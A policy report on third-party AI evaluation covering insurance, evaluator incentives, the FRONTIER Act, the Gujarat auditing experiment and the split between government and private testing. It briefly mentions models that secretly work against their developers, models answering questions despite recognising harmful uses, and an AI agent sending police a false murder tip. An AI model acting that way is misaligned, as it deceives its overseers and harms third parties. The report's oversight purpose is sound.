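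Demand for independent assessment can arise without a legal duty to be audited. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that markets can reduce AI risk by measuring and pricing it, including through insurance and procurement. An insurer that has to pay when an AI system causes harm has a reason to find out how dangerous the system is, and to charge less if an assessor finds it safe. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the safety-testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on many electrical products.

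Having insurers require audits works well for frequent, moderate losses. Suppose agents built on Heron damage customers' files, leading to 1,000 claims of $20,000 each a year, or $20 million in total. If a $4 million audit would halve the number of claims, the insurer would pay out $10 million less and could insist on the audit.

It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose Heron also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected cost to society is $50 million a year. But the insurer covers only the first $1 billion, so its expected cost is $1 million a year. A $4 million audit that halved the risk would save society $25 million a year and the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would not pay for it, and a developer that would go bankrupt long before paying $50 billion might not either.

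Insurers would also struggle to set the price, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk. A government could make developers carry more cover or pay into a common fund. American nuclear operators, for example, must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if a serious accident at any plant exceeds that cover. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

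Insurance also conflicts with the safe harbours in some private governance proposals, because companies buy liability insurance in case they lose a lawsuit. If certification protected Heron's developer from most lawsuits over misuse, the developer would need less insurance, and insurers would have less reason to check its work. Relying on existing liability law, which Clayton considers sufficient, would keep developers liable and give them a reason to buy insurance.

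Large customers can create demand faster than insurers can. A hospital group could refuse to buy Heron without an AAL-2 audit, and a bank could ask for a recent cyber evaluation. The federal government could require an assessment of every model it buys, as it already does for cloud services, and developers might then give the same report to other customers. This would give developers a clear reason to comply without a new licensing system.

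Private buyers still have little reason to pay for tests of risks to people outside the deal. The government has a broader interest in public safety and could require such tests in its contracts. But it could also use contract terms to reward friends and punish critics, which is a real concern after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Published requirements that apply to every bidder would make such abuse harder.

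## Whether evaluators paid by developers report honestly

A hospital that requires an audit before buying Heron still has to decide whether to believe the auditor. Heron's developer would usually choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to write a favorable report. Other industries have long had this problem, and researchers have run an experiment on it in one of them.

### Scholl's case against competing auditors

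Fathom describes its model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as a competitive marketplace of licensed organisations that developers opt into. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a marketplace will reward speed and low cost instead of safety.

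Scholl argues that AI developers want as little oversight as they can get, as builders do with fire codes. Customers usually push the other way, because they don't want to buy a building that could burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers will push as hard, because they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and some may take light oversight as a sign that a developer cares about features.

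Evaluators then compete for clients who want an easy pass. An evaluator that does more than the government's minimum is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it loses work. Penalties could change this, but Scholl expects them to be small and late. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. The penalties for credit rating agencies came about a decade after the bad ratings and never threatened the agencies' survival.

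If a lottery assigned evaluators to developers, no developer could choose a lenient evaluator. But evaluators would also have no clients to win, which Scholl thinks would destroy the competition that was supposed to make them improve their tests.

Most of this argument is plausible for a firm that depends on fees. It applies less well to METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments. The claim about lotteries is the weakest step, because evaluators can compete for something other than the developer's favour.

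### The replies so far

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for IVOs but don't discuss the evaluator's incentives. They compare having an outside evaluator with having none. They point out that the public knew what had happened in the July hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose it, and that Anthropic found its own incidents months late. An evaluator paid by Heron's developer has a conflict of interest, but a smaller one than the developer has.

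That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave testing to the developers. It doesn't fully answer Scholl, because a bad audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. Investors bought risky bonds before 2008 partly because a rating agency had called them safe. Freedman and Hadfield also present financial auditing as a model for AI, but Scholl draws several warnings from that industry.

Fathom comes closer to an answer in its statement on a bill in Congress, under which competing evaluators would all have to meet one public standard and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable in practice. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the bill would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models and have CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts, decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers of those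 models therefore could not avoid verification by leaving the scheme, but they could still change evaluators.

The bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives and Congress has not passed. Its IVO rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each developer would hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

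Under the bill, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. The government could also catch bad work by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Whether these measures would keep an evaluator honest depends on how large the penalty is, how soon it comes, and how likely it is.

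### When honesty pays

Let V be the value of the future business that an evaluator loses by writing a bad report, p the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L the present value of the penalty. An evaluator that cares only about money gains by reporting honestly when

p × L ≥ V

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from Heron's developer and expects four more annual contracts. At a discount rate of 10%, which makes a dollar next year worth about 91 cents today, the value of those contracts, V, is about $3.2 million. If the only penalty for lying is a fine of $745,000, the evaluator profits from lying even if it is certain to be caught, because the fine is less than a quarter of the value of the contracts it keeps by lying.

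Losing a licence would be a larger penalty. If it cost the evaluator $40 million, a 10% chance of immediate discovery would be just enough to make honesty more profitable than lying. If the discovery and the penalty came ten years later, the $40 million would be worth only $15.4 million today, and lying would again be more profitable.

Random re-checks raise p, and because they happen soon, they also keep L from shrinking. If a public body repeats one in five assessments within a year, and each repeat has an 80% chance of exposing a false report, the re-checks alone bring p to 16%.

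| Penalty | Chance of discovery (p) | Present value (L) | p × L | Does honesty pay when V is $3.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $745,000 fine, at once | 100% | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | No |
| $40 million loss, at once | 10% | $40 million | $4.0 million | Yes |
| $40 million loss, after ten years | 10% | $15.4 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $40 million loss, after one year, with re-checks | 16% | $36.4 million | $5.8 million | Yes |

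Re-checks need a real penalty behind them. Combined with the $745,000 fine, the same re-checks would give an expected penalty of only about $110,000.

The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, so it predicts some lies that real evaluators wouldn't tell. It also makes lying look more deliberate than it usually is. An evaluator that wants to please Heron's developer can ask questions a little clumsily, stop a few days early, and truthfully report that it found nothing. Such leniency is hard to prove, which keeps p low.

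### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the air and water, and send the results to the state regulator. The system had safeguards that some proposals for AI evaluation also include. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

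Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (some $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed this and gave the reports little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under the audit rule for private firms. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audit years, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

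In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where one would happen.

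In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check how honest the old system was, the researchers sent the same re-checkers to some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The second and third rows of the table below show how many readings of particulate matter (dust and soot in the air) fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

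| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had mostly recorded readings just below the limit to avoid attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors were still misreporting their readings.

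Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This is a moderate drop relative to how widely readings vary, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far over the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an accurate report.

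In the model, assignment and central pay removed most of V, and the re-checks raised p. The researchers introduced all three together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the researchers later added the accuracy bonus, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Plants would still look for lenient auditors if they could choose them, and an auditor who faced no re-checks could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before.

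The bonus counts against Scholl's claim that lotteries end competition, because auditors in Gujarat who could not compete for plants still competed to be accurate. A public body could create similar competition in AI by giving more work to evaluators that find more dangers. But the Gujarat bonus rewarded agreement with a standard measurement. A bonus of that kind would penalize an evaluator that invented a better test and found a danger in Heron that the re-checker missed.

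The trial also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The money in the central pool was raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether plants would have paid into a pool themselves. In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for environmental auditors in response to the experiment, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the reform.

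### Rating agencies before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could take the bonds to a more compliant agency. Government recognition of the agencies did not prevent this.

The research fits the idea that evaluators are lenient to avoid losing business. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The model predicts this when V rises, though the comparison was not an experiment. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of a single agency, where the staff who monitored complex mortgage bonds after the sale judged them more accurately than the staff who dealt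 with the business side. The difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion over ratings it had issued between 2004 and 2007. The settlement came at least seven years after the agency had earned the fees, and the people who had approved the ratings may well have changed jobs by then.

In 2008, New York's attorney general tried a narrower fix, getting the rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front so that they would be paid even if the bank didn't like the rating. But an agency that gave an unwelcome rating could still lose the bank's next deal. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It bars making an auditor's pay depend on the result of a developer's yearly compliance audit, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

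### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) blames these fees for Andersen's silence about the debts. The consulting work gave Andersen more to lose by reporting honestly, since an honest audit would have put both its auditing and consulting income at risk.

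Andersen is an awkward case for the model because it suffered the largest possible penalty, losing its clients and ceasing to practise as an auditor. Enron was a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a firm that weighed the whole of L should have been careful. One likely explanation is that firms don't make these decisions as a whole. The partners who handle a big client benefit most from keeping it, while thousands of colleagues share the loss if the audit turns out to be false. A large penalty on an AI evaluator may fail for the same reason if the person who signs the report gains most from keeping the client happy.

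Andersen's collapse also made the threat less believable to other firms. It left four large accounting firms, and Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying another for fear of leaving too few. This would be an even bigger problem in AI. If only three IVOs could assess a frontier model, all three would know that the government would hesitate to revoke a licence.

### German technical inspection

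In 1865 a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person. More than 20 businessmen responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection companies known as TÜV, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. Boiler owners paid for the inspections, just as banks paid for bond ratings. But the owners shared the cost of explosions through the insurance, so a lenient inspector would have cost them money, whereas a bank could sell a bad bond and leave the buyer with most of the loss.

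TÜV companies now inspect cars as well, in competition with other firms. The owner chooses and pays the inspector, which by Scholl's reasoning should lead to leniency, but several things limit it. The inspector works through a legally defined list of checks, and most cars need a new inspection every two years, often by someone who has no reason to cover up an earlier mistake. Most importantly, no single driver matters to the business. A station with 5,000 customers loses 0.02% of them if it fails a car and the owner goes elsewhere.

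The TÜV name does not guarantee a reliable inspection when those conditions are missing. In 2018 TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining company's dam at Brumadinho as stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019, killing about 270 people. The mining company was one large client, and dam inspectors have few chances to learn from small failures. A frontier AI evaluator's position would be closer to the dam inspector's than to the car inspector's.

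### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are about five leading developers, so an evaluator that works equally for all of them loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. It may also lose access to that developer's models, which a specialist can't replace by finding clients in another industry. V is therefore high even for a nonprofit that takes no fees, as METR's caution in drafting its OpenAI report suggests.

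Because disasters are rare, a lax evaluator may never lose its licence, though some false claims are easier to catch than others. Users may find out within days of release if an evaluator wrongly says that Heron's filters resist attack, but a false claim that Heron would not deceive its developer could go undetected for years. The FRONTIER Act allows revocation before anyone is hurt if the government finds that a verified model's risks are unacceptable, but officials would need the model to be re-checked to find that out.

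Re-checks are also harder in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney. Two honest evaluators can reach different results on Heron because one allowed it more tokens or wrote better prompts, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either was lax. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an evaluator could defend almost any verdict under that test. An examiner can avoid this problem by planting a known flaw in a model, because the right answer is then known in advance.

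Paying evaluators centrally cannot solve the problem of staff moving between evaluators and developers. An analyst who hopes to work for Heron's developer next year has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays her now. Many qualified people also already own shares in a developer they used to work for, and often cannot sell them for some time.

All four differences make honest reporting harder to secure than it was in Gujarat, so the experiment is better evidence that auditors paid by their clients misreport than that the same reforms would fix this for AI evaluators. It also shows that formal licensing and rotation requirements are not enough when the client still picks the auditor.

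### Pooled funding and assignment

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their 2025 estimate, this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, and the smallest contribution would equal CAISI's annual budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have to rotate after a set period.

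Paying evaluators from a shared fund would remove the direct link between a developer and its evaluator. But if contributions are voluntary, the fund itself would have a conflict of interest, because its largest contributor could pay less the next year if it kept hiring tough evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund, which might get it going quickly but would not solve this problem. A compulsory levy would solve it. The FRONTIER Act already makes developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering with the government, so Congress could use the same method to pay evaluators.

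Someone also has to match evaluators with developers. If Heron's developer could still choose from the fund's list, it would choose the most lenient evaluator. A public body could instead draw lots among evaluators qualified in each subject, with perhaps three in the draw for biology. Developers would need a right to object for good reason, such as an evaluator's poor security or tie to a competitor.

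Yearly lotteries would waste a lot of effort, because an evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of start-up time. A three-year term that the developer could not end early would keep most of the lottery's benefit. Another risk is that officials at the public body who favour some companies could also favour some evaluators. A published lottery would limit their influence over the draw, but they would still decide which evaluators could enter it.

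Paying evaluators from a common pool and assigning them to developers are the remedies with the best evidence, and the current American proposals mostly lack both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own IVO. The bill's extra assessments could serve as re-checks, but they would happen when an official requested one, and the provision does not require a different IVO to do them. A small change to the text could make these assessments random and give them to someone other than the original IVO.

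### Other business and personal ties

After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. The same rule for AI evaluators would cover Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic, and it would stop Apollo from selling its monitoring tool to a developer whose monitoring it assesses. Small evaluators may need the extra income, however, so a limit works best if money from a fund replaces what they lose.

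Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They don't recommend excluding everyone who owns shares in a developer, since this could leave too few qualified auditors. Instead, they recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs. This is a sensible compromise while the field is small. But disclosure does little to change what a shareholder wants, so the lead auditor has to be able to overrule the rest of the team.

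### Publication and legal protection

A right to publish makes poor testing more likely to be discovered, because other specialists can read what an evaluator did to Heron and for how long, and can spot clumsy prompts. Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act requires, also prevents the developer from privately getting it softened first. But a developer that dislikes a published report can still drop the evaluator, so evaluators who publish need some protection against retaliation. Koivula and Tlaie propose a confidential channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

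Researchers who aren't under contract to the developer can test Heron once it is on sale and contradict a lenient report without risking a contract. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop, summarised by Freedom to Tinker, called for safe harbours to protect such researchers from legal action. People who find flaws in ordinary software have settled customs about whom to tell and when, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that with AI he simply wrote a paper and posted it online.

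A safe harbour of this kind costs little and takes nothing from victims, unlike one that shields developers from lawsuits. It would need limits so that it didn't protect someone who attacked a hospital's systems and claimed to be doing research.

### Liability for negligent audits

Victims could also have the right to sue an evaluator that carelessly approved Heron. In principle this raises L to the size of the harm, but an evaluator can't pay more than it has. A firm with $5 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $5 million, whether its mistake contributes to $10 million of damage or $10 billion.

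Compulsory insurance would increase the amount an evaluator could pay in damages and give an insurer a reason to inspect the evaluator's work. It might also drive out nonprofits that couldn't afford the premium. Evaluators that fear a lawsuit may also obscure important findings with long lists of warnings. The FRONTIER Act's exception could encourage this too, because an IVO that lists every conceivable weakness is more likely to have mentioned the one that mattered. Requiring evaluators to rank the problems they find would make it harder to hide the serious ones.

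Lawsuits come after the damage, which is the weakness Scholl sees in fines. The Dispatch made a related objection to private AI governance in 2025, arguing that a lawsuit years later may not deter developers who expect their models to transform the world. Evaluators seldom have such expectations, so the prospect of paying damages is more of a threat to them. Liability would work best against the most obvious negligence, such as reporting a test that nobody ran. Random re-checks are more likely to catch an evaluator that ran the test but didn't try very hard.

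## Which evaluations suit government and which suit private evaluators

Random re-checks can keep private evaluators honest only if someone outside the market has the skill to do them. A government that employs people with that skill also has to decide which tests they should run and which it can leave to private firms.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, sets out a method for deciding which evaluations suit government and which suit private evaluators. Its 15 authors include staff of Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI, and they don't all endorse every point.

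### Four ways to develop a test

The memo is about developing an evaluation, which includes deciding what danger to look for, writing the questions or building the test environment, and setting the scoring rules. Running the evaluation and interpreting the result are separate jobs, but they overlap with development because someone who doesn't know how a test works can easily misread its score.

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Disadvantages |
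|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Information security, independence from AI companies, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up private evaluators |
| A government institute with contractors | Specialised expertise, access to classified information, easier oversight | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Teams can repeat each other's work and try experimental methods | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
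| AI companies | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

Governments or AI companies could pay for the grants, though company funding would bring back the problem of evaluators depending on developers. Companies could develop their own tests voluntarily or because a law required it.

### The criteria and the two steps

Thurnherr and colleagues count nine criteria but number only eight. Four depend on the risk and four on the test method.

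| Criterion | What to ask about a test of Heron |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | How rare is the expertise, for example in virology? |
| Secrecy | Does the work need classified information? |
| Urgency | Could the harm come soon, and is there already an adequate test? |
| Incentives | How bad would the harm be, and who really wants to prevent it? |
| Access | Does the test need Heron's internals, or only answers to questions? |
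| Cost | Who can afford the experts, data and computing? |
| Knowledge of the method | Who knows how to get the best performance from a model? |
| Verifiability | Could a public body tell whether the test works? |

Their worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

The first step is to use the criteria to identify which actors could develop the test. The second is to choose the most suitable of them by asking which would be quickest or most efficient, and which is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable actor has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether, and how quickly, government staff would notice a defect in that actor's test. A developer can therefore be a reasonable choice when its work is easy to check.

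### Weapons knowledge and network attacks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Heron can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The tester may need classified information and a version of Heron that doesn't refuse. Some private staff have security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues think large-scale development with classified material is difficult for private firms, and impossible with the most sensitive material. That leaves only the government, so they assign this test to a public institute.

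Much of the testing in biology doesn't require secret information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Scale AI's research arm published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices who could use language models did better than those who had only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend paying several third parties to run studies of this kind, because there are many uncertain ways a model could help with a weapon. They would also consider requiring AI companies to develop some tests that others can verify.

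Private and government evaluations complement each other. For example, a private team might find that Heron helps novices grow a harmless virus. A government scientist with a security clearance could then judge whether growing the virus is the step that usually stops people from making a dangerous one.

Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tests of cyber misuse in which the tester can only send requests to the model. Expertise exists inside and outside government, and most of the information is unclassified. The results are fairly easy to check, because a second team can rerun the attack and read the log of commands. The government should still build any test range that copies a real power station or military network, since the layout would help an attacker.

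The cyber tests that went wrong in 2026 suggest that the choice of evaluator should also depend on how dangerous the test is to run. A small firm may be excellent at writing the tasks but unable to run them safely. It could then hand them to a better-equipped tester.

### Models that work against their developers

Testing whether Heron secretly works against its developer's intentions requires little classified information but a lot of access. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is hard to assess without methods that examine a model's inner workings. Training records also help. Most of the expertise is in the AI companies and a few private groups, such as METR, Apollo and Redwood. UK AISI also works on loss of control, but CAISI's mandate doesn't mention it.

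The developer is the most capable evaluator, but it has a strong interest in a reassuring result. Relying on an evaluator with that conflict of interest is a poor choice here because a public body might take years to discover that a test had missed the problem.

The best arrangement is probably a publicly funded private evaluator working inside the company, with a public body negotiating its access. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that a public body negotiate access for evaluating risks that would harm people outside the company, and add that this would let the government see the contracts between evaluators and developers. METR's position at Anthropic shows that private staff can get the access. But METR negotiated it with a company that had offered to embed evaluators, and a less willing developer might refuse unless a public body with some legal power asked.

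### Company security, safety policies and everyday reliability

The memo covers tests of models, but its criteria can also apply to audits of companies. Suppose an auditor has to check whether Heron's developer limits access to the weights and follows its own safety policy. She needs logs, staff interviews and security auditing experience, but little access to Heron itself. Many private firms have this experience, and a second auditor can check her work against the same records, so private auditors suit the job well.

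Private auditors are less suited to judging whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Government agencies know more about how such services break in, and some of that knowledge is secret. An agency could test the defences itself and give the auditor a simple verdict.

The case for a private market is strongest for tests of reliability in ordinary commercial use. The customer usually suffers when Heron makes a mistake, so it has a reason to pay for a good test, and testing doesn't have to wait for a government office to learn about dentistry or shipping. The tests can still be hard to design. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the correct flight yet make a huge mistake along the way. A test that checks only the booking would miss that mistake.

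Governments may want to help where errors have serious consequences or local law matters. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test that Scale built with Singapore's media and technology regulator. The test covers 1,860 situations under Singaporean law and checks, among other things, whether a model recognises when it needs more facts. A private company can write the questions, but a public partner helps make the test relevant to the country.

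The market works less well when a mistake hurts someone other than the customer. The Associated Press describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent's user may have lost nothing, so such cases need either a public test or a law that makes users and developers liable for the harm.

### Where the criteria conflict

The people with the most expertise and access are often the least independent, and the criteria don't specify how much independence to give up for better expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every decision.

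Urgency makes the conflict worse. Suppose Heron launches in four weeks, and its developer could build a test in two weeks, a private evaluator in six and the government in twenty. Only the developer could finish before launch. If the test is a simulated network attack, the government could accept the developer's version and rerun it before launch. If the test is meant to detect deception, a quick check would show very little. The government could then treat the developer's result as provisional and pay for an independent test, but if the harm could be catastrophic, it would be safer to delay the launch.

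Because the tests that only the government can develop are secret, outsiders can't repeat them to verify the results. A second agency with the right clearances could check them, but it would answer to the same president.

The memo lists independence as an advantage of government institutes but doesn't account for political pressure of the kind CAISI faced in 2026. An administration in a dispute with Heron's developer would have its own conflict of interest in judging whether Heron was safe. A private evaluator could then be the more independent choice, even for a severe risk.

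### What came of Scale's authorisation

In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, but smaller developers had no similar route to testing.

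Under the plan, the institute and Scale AI would develop tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could test its model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Scale stressed that sharing was optional. This would make the plan attractive to developers but also let them keep bad results private.

The first published product, the DualChem chemistry benchmark, came 20 months later. The government had chosen the subject, and Scale kept the data private. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got around half the questions right. The test also produced a useful finding about safeguards. FedScoop reports that models usually answered questions even when they recognised the potential for harmful uses, and that they didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

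But a benchmark is a much smaller achievement than a testing service open to every developer. FedScoop's report on DualChem names no developer that used the service to share results with a government. Scale said it couldn't give details of its other work with CAISI, so there may have been some testing that has not been made public.

Scale's independence also changed after the government authorised it to test models. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive left to join Meta, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*. Meta is one of the developers whose models Scale might test. Scale also sells training data to AI companies, so it could profit both from preparing models and from examining them. When an evaluator's ownership changes this much, its authorisation should lapse or at least be reviewed again.

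Joint development limits the damage from such conflicts. If CAISI holds the DualChem questions, its own chemists can run them on Meta's models and check Scale's scores. This would be harder if Scale had developed the test alone.

### CAISI's work with OpenMined and the federal buyer

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data that its owners can't share. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential. For example, SecureBio might want to hide its questions from Heron's developer, which doesn't want to give SecureBio the model's weights. Software could run the test and release only the result that both had agreed to share.

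This could let more private evaluators work on sensitive subjects without each needing an office inside the developer. It wouldn't prove that the developer had supplied the same version of Heron that it sells. Evaluators also learn less from a score than from reading what the model did, and a system that hides the transcripts to protect secrets could also hide cheating.

CAISI also agreed in March to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing systems before agencies adopt them, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. CAISI would develop the methods, and each agency could apply them to its own work. This arrangement suits tests of everyday reliability,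 because the tax office and a veterans' hospital need different things from the same model.

Buying AI systems also gives the government a right of access that CAISI's voluntary agreements don't. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the GSA was circulating a draft contract clause that would let the government evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The GSA didn't tell FedScoop whether it would publish the results.

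### The consortium proposed in 2023

In an earlier plan, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed giving the coordinating job to an international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them, and coordinate the response when evaluators found something dangerous. They listed only six third-party evaluators of societal-scale risks, including Apollo, RAND and Scale, and worried about duplicated work and a race to the bottom.

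One argument for a consortium is that it would reduce the number of separate relationships. Suppose there are five developers, six evaluators and ten governments. If each has to deal with every member of the other two groups, there are 140 relationships (30 + 50 + 60). If they all deal with one consortium instead, there are 21. A small evaluator would no longer have to negotiate access with each developer separately, and a small country could get results without building its own institute.

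The drawback of a consortium is that developers would belong to the body that decides how to test them. They might use that position to keep difficult subjects off the agenda, and a consortium without legal powers couldn't stop them from leaving. Governments would also hesitate to share secret findings with an international group that included private companies.

In September, California state senator Jerry McNerney called on countries and AI companies to create standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A common standard would save evaluators some effort, but someone would still have to assign the evaluations.

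### The jobs that remain with government

Even if private firms ran most tests, the government would still need to fund research into measurement. A better method helps every evaluator, so the firm that invents it may earn little from sharing it. The funding would have to continue because tests become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer reveal much about the latest models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Public bodies can also give tools away, as UK AISI does with Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

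Reference tests would make private results comparable. If one firm tests Heron and another tests a competitor, a difference in scores may come from the models or from the testers' skill. A common test with secret questions can help separate these causes. In July NIST announced a similar programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. It will use exclusive data to grade models in select areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If CAISI got 70% from Heron on such a test and a private firm got only 45%, the firm probably hadn't drawn out Heron's full ability.

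Buyers can use accreditation to identify competent evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues see it as a way to endorse good evaluators without barring others from the field. They also suggest that the government temporarily take on some of the evaluators' legal liability, since a small firm might otherwise accept an exploitative contract for fear of a lawsuit.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from industry fees. This combines the remedies that worked in Gujarat, except that developers would choose whether to pay the fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and they conclude that Congress should secure a role for agencies in overseeing private auditors.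 This loss of independence could also affect the clearinghouse, so its rules for assigning auditors would need protection from political interference.

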